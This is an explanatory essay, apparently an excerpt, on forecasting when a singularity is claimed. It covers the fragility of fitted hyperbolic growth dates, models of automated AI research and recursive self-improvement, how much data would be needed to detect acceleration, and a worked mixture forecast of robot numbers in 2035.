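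### Why fitted dates are fragile

The rule also gives the time left until the singularity:

time left = 1 / ((p − 1) × present growth rate)

Suppose a fleet was growing at 20% a year when it had 100,000 robots, and at 30% a year when it had 200,000. The growth rate rose by half while the size doubled, so p − 1 = log 1.5 / log 2, or 0.585. The time left until the singularity is 1/(0.585 × 0.30), which is 5.7 years.

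Now suppose the second growth rate was slightly wrong. If it was 35%, the singularity is 3.5 years away, and if it was 25%, it is more than 12 years away. If it was 20%, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. An error of a few percentage points in one growth rate, which is common in new industries, can move the date by years or remove it.

More data would narrow the range, but old data are often poor. For the year 1, the 1960 equation gives about 95 million people, while most modern estimates are 170 million or more. Old figures also strongly influence the fitted slope because they lie far from the rest.

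The stated error can also mislead. The "plus or minus 5.5 years" given in 1960 was the uncertainty about T if the equation was right. It didn't account for the chance that the equation was wrong, which turned out to be the larger problem. Hanson fitted a similar history with a series of exponential modes, and his curve never reaches infinity. Two equations can fit the same past data closely and still give very different forecasts, so a close fit is weak evidence for the predicted date.

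### The same equation for AI research

Hyperbolic growth has returned as an idea about software. In September 2026 a group that included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asked how AI progress would change if AI systems did all AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe progress with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

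growth of A per unit of time = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much more progress extra labour produces, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so Chan and colleagues make E proportional to A. The right-hand side is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), which is the earlier rule with p = 1 + λ − β.

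So p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this comparison as the returns ratio, r = λ/β. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is above 1, progress speeds up.

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39. The two values are close only because β is close to 1.

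With p = 1.39, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent progress, and add up the time for nine doublings. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings continued forever, software quality would become infinite after 19 months. Both periods are counted from when AI systems take over all of the research, which has not happened yet.

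These dates are as fragile as the one for the robot fleet. Keeping β at 1.01 and changing only r gives the following times to infinity:

| Returns ratio r | Months from full automation to infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10 |
| 1.39 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 34 |
| 1.05 | 131 |
| 1 or less | never |

We can't yet tell from the data which row is right. Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values below 1. Li and colleagues calculated how such uncertainty affects a forecast, using an assumed distribution for r that matches the first range. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for a singularity after full automation is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r only just above 1 produce enormously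 long waits. A single expected date for the singularity would therefore be meaningless, even for someone sure that one was coming.

The estimate of λ is also surprising. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The estimate of r could still be right, because Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β together, and a lower λ would probably have come with a lower β. But a lower λ could change the timing. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and p only 1.28, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

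Chan and colleagues discuss several other reasons for caution:

- The computing power available for AI research grew quickly over the same years as the software improved. Some of the progress that the study attributes to research may really have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high.
- The study measured labour by counting the authors of published papers, which leaves out anyone who doesn't publish.
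- Economists have checked this kind of equation against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether it holds at the speeds in question.
- On the other side, the study mostly leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

### What "infinity" means in these models

Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where their equation stops describing the world, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. They also say that r must eventually fall below 1, when AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. This seems the right way to read any such model. A hyperbola fitted population growth well for centuries before it stopped fitting, and an equation for AI could fail in the same way after a shorter period.

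In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that infinity is harder to reach than the equation implies. In the equation, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. People or machines must design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the steps. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

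That is hard to imagine with today's methods. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve a model without repeating the whole run.

Growth can still be fast with a minimum generation time. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay of three months to the equation, with r = 1.39. Software quality no longer reached infinity, but its logarithm eventually doubled about every six months. At that pace, software that had become a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better six months later, and a trillion times better six months after that. For a robotics forecaster, this would be nearly as disruptive as a true singularity. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the growth rate rises with size, and for how long, than whether the curve reaches infinity.

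### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Chan and colleagues' equation applies to a future in which AI systems do all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the present, when people and AI systems work together. They look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and amount of computing power stayed the same.

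They multiply the strengths of three links, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

1. The first link is the return to research, which is the returns ratio again, this time for labour and computing power combined. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing a given result needs, by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
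2. The second link runs from AI capabilities to research. It is the percentage by which one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research.
3. The third link runs from algorithmic efficiency back to capabilities. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The second link is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since AI coding agents came into use. Doubling the efficiency of the software would have to double the research effort, but currently raises it by only about half, so on these numbers AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

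The best score on the index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If each point raised research productivity by 9%, productivity would grow about 3.3-fold each year. At 15% a point, it would grow about sevenfold. Forecasters could look for gains of this size in developers' reports, though they would also have to check that the gains came from better models and not from more computers.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first link. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they list others, from 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to ten times for the whole process. If research effort still tripled each year, the 2.5-times estimate would raise the threshold from 15% to 18%. The ten-times estimate would lower it to about 7%, and the present loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. These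 two estimates cover different parts of the work, so neither can simply replace the tripling estimate, but they show that forecasters can't tell from the available data whether the loop would fade or sustain itself.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The full paper adds that the second link appears to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues read the same work as a sign that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. That is a fair reading of the direction, but the evidence for it comes largely from what developers say about themselves.

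Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. An acceleration might also be narrow, making AI systems much better at optimizing algorithms but not at most of the tasks people pay for. In that case the exponent for AI software could be above 1 while the exponent for robots stayed below it. A forecaster should therefore measure p for the quantity being forecast rather than use a value from another series.

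### What developers measure

Most of the evidence about the second link comes from the companies that build AI systems. It includes Anthropic's figures, mentioned earlier, for how much of its code Claude writes and how much of its research Claude leads. Cunningham et al. and Li et al. report several other figures.

| Measure | Reported figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code approved per engineer per day | About eight times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
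| Running time of AI agents | 3.1 workdays for each human workday, mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of research computing used to run AI coding tools | Grew 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Speed-up that technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
| Speed-up that staff report | About four times | Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview |

These numbers all show that developers use AI much more than before, but none of them measures how much faster research is going. Running time and computing power are inputs, and both increase even when an agent works all night on a bad idea.

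Lines of code are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The researcher's whole job then becomes less than 1.8 times as fast. AI can also write more lines of code for the same task.

The reported speed-ups come closest to measuring the right quantity, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, though they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, so the result is weak evidence of their effect, but it still shows how unreliable such estimates can be.

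Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a randomized trial would better measure the benefit of extra capability. A company could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much each group achieves. Repeating this with each new model would show whether a point on the index is worth 9%, 15% or something else, and whether the figure is rising. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders have no data on how much goes to running AI systems.

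### How long proof would take

Even if companies published everything, a forecaster would need time to tell acceleration from steady growth, because progress is uneven and a few quick advances can be luck. Li and colleagues calculated how much data a forecaster would need to tell the two apart under ideal conditions. Their preprint appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

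In their model, software quality rises in separate improvements, all of the same size, that arrive at random times. An observer records how long each one takes and then chooses between two possibilities. Either improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, which means exponential growth, or each one makes the next arrive slightly sooner, which leads to a singularity. When each improvement has only a small effect on that rate, the number the observer has to see is approximately

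n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

The number z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in either direction. The number ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. It equals ε × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement and ε is p − 1.

For improvements of 10% and Chan and colleagues' value of ε = 0.39:

- ℓ = 0.39 × log 1.1 = 0.0372, and ℓ^(−2/3) = 8.98.
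- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 3.19.
- n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, so the observer needs 29 improvements.

By then the software is about 16 (1.1²⁹) times as good as at the start. This approximation is slightly too low. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 improvements and a 17-fold gain, which take 11.4 months on average. The expected time to infinity is 17.0 months, which is less than the 19 months in Chan and colleagues' series because smaller steps let growth start accelerating before the first doubling is complete.

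It takes so many improvements because steady growth and acceleration look almost the same at first. On average, the second improvement arrives only about 4% sooner under acceleration, and waiting times vary randomly by far more than that. The difference grows with each improvement, so later ones are much more informative. Thirty improvements would take about 18.6 months on average under steady growth, compared with 11.4 under acceleration.

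The size of the improvements makes a large difference.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Total gain by then | Expected months until then | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can recognize the acceleration with most of the time before the singularity still left if progress consists of many small advances, but only almost at the end if it depends on a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows which case describes AI research, and there is no agreed way to decide what counts as one improvement.

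These results assume an observer who sees every improvement as soon as it happens and knows when the acceleration would have started, how fast improvements arrived before it, and exactly how strong it would be. Real observers see only products, papers and occasional company reports. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that would be about 46 improvements and 14 of the 17 months. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

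Some of the assumptions may instead make the model understate how much time forecasters would have. The observer in the model sees only the arrival times, while real forecasters could also use surveys, spending figures and randomized trials. A good trial of the second link might reveal a self-sustaining loop before the growth figures did. The calculation also omits delays, shortages of computing power and physical limits, any of which would leave more time. Li and colleagues say their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

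Still, the result weakens the case for waiting until the data prove a singularity claim, which is a common response. In the 10% case, someone who waits for 95% confidence would have about five and a half months left on average, which is too little if they need a year to prepare. Accepting a 20% chance of being wrong in either direction helps only a little. The formula then gives about 19 improvements, which take 8.6 months and leave a little over eight months. Forecasters may therefore have to work with probabilities well short of proof.

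An inconclusive record should barely change anyone's estimate of whether growth is steady or heading for a singularity. In the model, both steady growth and acceleration would produce such a record for most of a year.

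## How to forecast while the claim is undecided

If Li and colleagues are right, nobody may be able to prove that growth is heading for a singularity until most of the time to prepare has gone. A forecaster can still give useful numbers in the meantime, by making one forecast for each possibility and averaging them according to how likely each possibility is. This is a mixture forecast, and it takes seven steps:

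1. Ask which series a singularity would change, by how much and by when.
2. Write resolution criteria, the rules that decide how the question came out.
3. Forecast the series separately for each regime, meaning a stretch of time in which one set of growth rules holds.
4. Give each regime a probability.
5. Name early signs that are likelier in one regime than in the other.
6. Update the probabilities when the signs appear or fail to appear.
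7. Score the forecasts.

In a hypothetical example, a government asks a forecaster in late 2026 how many robots will be in use at the end of 2035. An adviser objects that a singularity will make any answer worthless.

### Turning the objection into a question

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into dated outcomes, scenarios ("if X happens, so will Y"), plans, and general statements about the field. It also classifies them by their support, which might be a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement. The adviser's claim is a general statement supported by a philosophical argument, but it also implies a dated prediction, that the singularity will arrive before 2035.

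The next step is to restate the claim as something that evidence could prove false. One version is "The number of robots will depart from its past trend before 2035." Another is "Once a singularity begins, forecasts of the number of robots will score no better than a simple baseline." The second is closer to what the adviser means, and people can test it only if they keep making forecasts.

Armstrong and his co-authors warn against choosing whichever version of a claim is easiest to attack. They also find that extraction usually weakens a claim. For example, the mathematical argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance seems to rule out superhuman AI. But a machine could still outperform people in every situation they will ever meet.

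The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. For models that extend a pattern without explaining it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Hanson's growth modes do badly on this check, because the ancient Greeks might have started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialized late. The steady improvement of computer chips does better. Nobody can observe these other histories, so the check is more useful for finding where people disagree than for refuting a model. In the adviser's case, the main hidden assumption is that whatever speeds up AI research will also speed up factories.

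The wording of the question matters just as much. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Counting those would already put the answer far above anything the government had in mind. The forecaster therefore counts only industrial robots, plus humanoids and other mobile robots with arms that did paid work during 2035. IFR's figures will provide most of the count. Sales figures would miss robots that a company builds for its own factories, so a panel of three statisticians will estimate those.

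The forecaster also needs a rule for deciding which regime holds. The singularity regime holds if, by the end of 2031, AI systems do most of the engineering and robots do most of the factory work at the companies that make most of the world's robots. Otherwise the ordinary regime holds. The rule doesn't include the number of robots, because defining a regime by a huge number of robots would make a forecast of a huge number true by definition.

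### A forecast for each regime

About five million industrial robots are in use. If robots last 12 years and factories keep installing 603,000 a year, as in 2025, about 7.2 million will be in use at the end of 2035. If installations rise to the IFR's forecast of 806,000 in 2029 and then stay there, the total will be about 8.9 million. For the ordinary regime, the forecaster chooses an average of 8 million and an 80% range of 6 to 10 million.

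Forecasters have no past data on a singularity, but physical constraints would still apply. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, asked what would happen if robots' abilities improved sharply at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, though that is about 30 times as many as companies made in 2025.

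They concluded that makers could plausibly be producing 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If production was 7.5 million a year at that point and kept doubling every 15 months, makers would add about 200 million robots by the end of 2035. If it doubled every two years, they would add about 100 million. American fighter plane production grew faster than either during the Second World War, by a factor of 2.8 a year, but for a shorter time. The forecaster settles on an average of 200 million and an 80% range of 50 to 400 million.

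A believer in the horizon claim will say that this second forecast is uninformative. Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary people would run the expansion, and mostly set aside robots that build robots. A superintelligence might do without reducers, or have no use for robots at all, so the true number could be ten billion or zero. This is a fair criticism of the range, which is probably too narrow.

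Even if the critic is right that nobody can say anything about the second regime, a forecaster can still put a lower bound on the overall probability. If the ordinary regime has an 85% chance, and there is an 80% chance of 6 to 10 million robots within it, the overall chance of a number in that range is at least 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. The horizon claim makes the whole forecast uninformative only for someone who is certain that the singularity will arrive in time.

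Economists also disagree with the claim that such a regime leaves them nothing to forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports what experts expect if AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. They forecast American economic growth of about 4% a year, and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. That growth rate is far below the 20% that Nordhaus used as a sign of a singularity, so these experts don't expect one even when they assume rapid progress. Their forecasts may be wrong, but they are specific enough to test.

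### Choosing the weights

The forecaster gives the ordinary regime 85% and the singularity regime 15%. The roboticist Alan Winfield would object to discussing the singularity regime at all. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he argued that singling out one unlikely idea gives it more importance than it deserves and distracts people from dangers such as climate change and bioterrorism. He compared it to faster-than-light travel. Someone who heard enough nightmare stories about the misuse of such travel might want to stop all research on it, although nobody has any reason to expect it soon.

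Winfield is right that asking a question can influence the answer. People who would never have thought of a singularity may give it a 15% chance simply because somebody asked. One safeguard is to list the alternatives to a singularity before assigning any probabilities. The forecaster might then move ten percentage points from the ordinary regime to a boom without a singularity, in which the number of robots reaches 25 million. That raises the overall average by less than two million, but it might matter a great deal to a company that makes robot parts.

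The comparison with faster-than-light travel is weaker because physics gives a strong reason to think such travel is impossible, while nobody has found a comparable reason to think machines can't design and build other machines. Forecasters can include the singularity without considering it likely. Someone who still shares Winfield's doubts can give it a probability of 1%, which makes the average about 10 million.

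The numbers in this example are made up, and critics may complain that a real forecaster's are too. The forecaster could at least show the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that capable general-purpose robots arrive by 2029. If they do, there is a 70% chance that AI takes over most of the engineering by the end of 2031. If that happens too, there is a 70% chance that robots take over most of the factory work. Multiplying the three gives about a 15% chance that all of this happens. Critics can then say which of the three numbers they reject. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking problems up this way because experts generally do better on problems they can divide into parts.

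The forecaster can also compare the result with other people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In its spring 2026 survey, experts gave an average chance of 11% that AI's effects by 2040 would rank with the rise of humans, the highest level on the survey's scale. Superforecasters gave 8.5%. These figures suggest that 15% by 2035 is rather high, although the questions differ.

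However, averages leave out a lot of uncertainty. The institute's survey paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who consults just one expert will therefore see only part of the uncertainty.

### Why the average and the median differ

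The average of the combined forecast is 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 200, or about 37 million robots. The median, which has an even chance of being too high or too low, is only about 8 million, because the ordinary regime has 85% of the probability.

Neither number is a good summary. The median barely reflects the singularity regime, and the average falls between 10 and 50 million, a range to which the forecaster gives only a 10% chance. An agency large enough to inspect 37 million robots would be much too big in one regime and much too small in the other. Publishing both forecasts with their weights is better.

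The average is still useful when costs rise in proportion to the number of robots. If the government spent $10 a year inspecting each robot in use, the expected bill would be about $370 million, although the most likely bill would be about $80 million.

### What an early sign can do

Companies have to make parts before they can assemble robots, so a surge in parts production could be an early sign of a surge in robots. Denain and Rivière think that output of reducers will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, but that it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. The forecaster's chosen sign is that the world makes at least five times as many high-precision reducers in 2029 as in 2025. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.6 under the singularity regime and 0.1 under the ordinary one.

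If the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the singularity regime:

(0.15 × 0.6) / (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.175 = 51%

If it doesn't appear, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.9 gives about 7%.

| | Before 2029 | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the singularity regime | 15% | 51% | 7% |
| Average number of robots | 37 million | 107 million | 22 million |
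| Median number of robots | 8 million | about 30 million | 8 million |
| Chance of more than 50 million | 14% | 46% | 7% |

The sign has a 17.5% chance of appearing, so the forecaster should expect the singularity to look less likely after 2029. If it does, sceptics shouldn't treat the drop as a refutation, because the forecaster predicted it. The median also becomes very unstable once the two regimes are about equally likely, and here it falls in the gap between them.

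The result depends more on the 0.1 than on the 0.6. If an ordinary boom could produce the sign with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability of the singularity regime would rise to only 35%. The forecaster should therefore work hardest to imagine how the sign might appear without a singularity. A second sign adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. For example, strong sales of humanoids would almost certainly accompany strong sales of their gears.

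Signs can also stop being good evidence when people deliberately produce them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional questions about what tends to accompany an event from causal questions about what the event brings about. For example, a government could pay companies to build reducer factories, producing the sign without making a singularity more likely.

### Plans that work without agreed probabilities

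Some people think that planners in this position should stop arguing about probabilities. Lempert (2019) warned in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that searching for predictions in a fast-changing world can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Lempert and Popper say they began developing their alternative in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organization, while working on climate change and the end of communism in eastern Europe. Planners using the method start with a proposed plan, test it against a very large number of possible futures, find where it fails, and revise it. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well whatever happens. RAND uses the method for water, energy and coastal protection.

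The government in the example has three options for a robot safety agency. The table shows what each would cost, including harm from accidents.

| Plan | Cost in the ordinary regime | Cost in the singularity regime |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $2,000 million |
| Build a full agency now | $500 million | $500 million |
| Train a small staff and expand if necessary | $50 million | $700 million |

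The small staff is never the cheapest option, but at worst it costs $200 million more than the best plan for that regime. The full agency costs up to $500 million more than the best plan, and doing nothing costs up to $1,500 million more.

If p is the probability of the singularity regime, the average cost in millions of dollars is 50 + 650p for the small staff, 2,000p for doing nothing, and 500 for the full agency. The small staff is the best choice on average for any p between about 4% and 69%, so people who put the chance at 5% and at 60% can support the same plan. The early sign could move the forecaster's estimate from 15% to either 51% or 7%, but the small staff would still be the best choice.

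This is the best answer to the complaint about invented probabilities, because the parties can agree on a decision without agreeing on a prediction. In a chart of the method, Lempert contrasts "predict then act" with "agree on decisions". As with the $1 million precaution, planners facing a large but uncertain effect often need to know only whether its probability is above or below a threshold.

Planners who use this method still need probabilities. They have to choose which futures to test and estimate the losses in each. If they included a future in which safety agencies were useless, every plan would fail, and they could exclude that future only by judging it too unlikely. The probability would also matter near a threshold. Robust planning and the mixture forecast therefore work best together, because planners can use the forecast to see which disagreements affect the decision.

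### How forecasters handle it today

Forecasters already use parts of this procedure for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Then they gave a date, assuming this happens. To qualify, a system doesn't need a robot body, but it must beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

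The median expert gave the event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050 as readers could easily assume. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

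Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of advanced AI, has also stated that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each of the group's three forecasters combines estimates from three methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers, one on METR's task lengths, and one on AI companies' revenue.

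In a simple version of the first method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be late 2027.

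Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in 2025. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 if it continues at 60%. He finds it encouraging that the methods give similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

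These dates assume that nothing slows AI down, so anyone who uses them for planning also has to account for the case where something does. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of no slowdown is 70%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. That result still covers only software that writes code, so a robotics forecaster would also have to estimate how long factories take to follow.

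Both groups revise their forecasts in public. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's effects by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.9 to 8.1.

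### Keeping score

Forecasters shouldn't judge their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues divided Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. A score of 42% is still impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but the assessments Kurzweil commissioned were much more favorable, counting 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one case and 127 out of 147 in another.

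Scores can also reveal a consistent bias. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

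More recent forecasts may also be too cautious. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. It had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Starting from 1.5 hours and assuming a four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of more than six hours.

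This record gives a forecaster good reason to raise estimates for AI software, but less reason to raise them for robots. IFR's longer-range forecasts of robot installations were too high more often than too low. In the example, the forecaster might raise the estimated chance that AI takes over most of the engineering and leave the forecast for factory building unchanged.

One count of robots in 2035 can't show whether 15% was the right probability, because that requires the outcomes of many claims given similar probabilities. The forecaster can learn something sooner by also forecasting robot installations and reducer output for each year until then.
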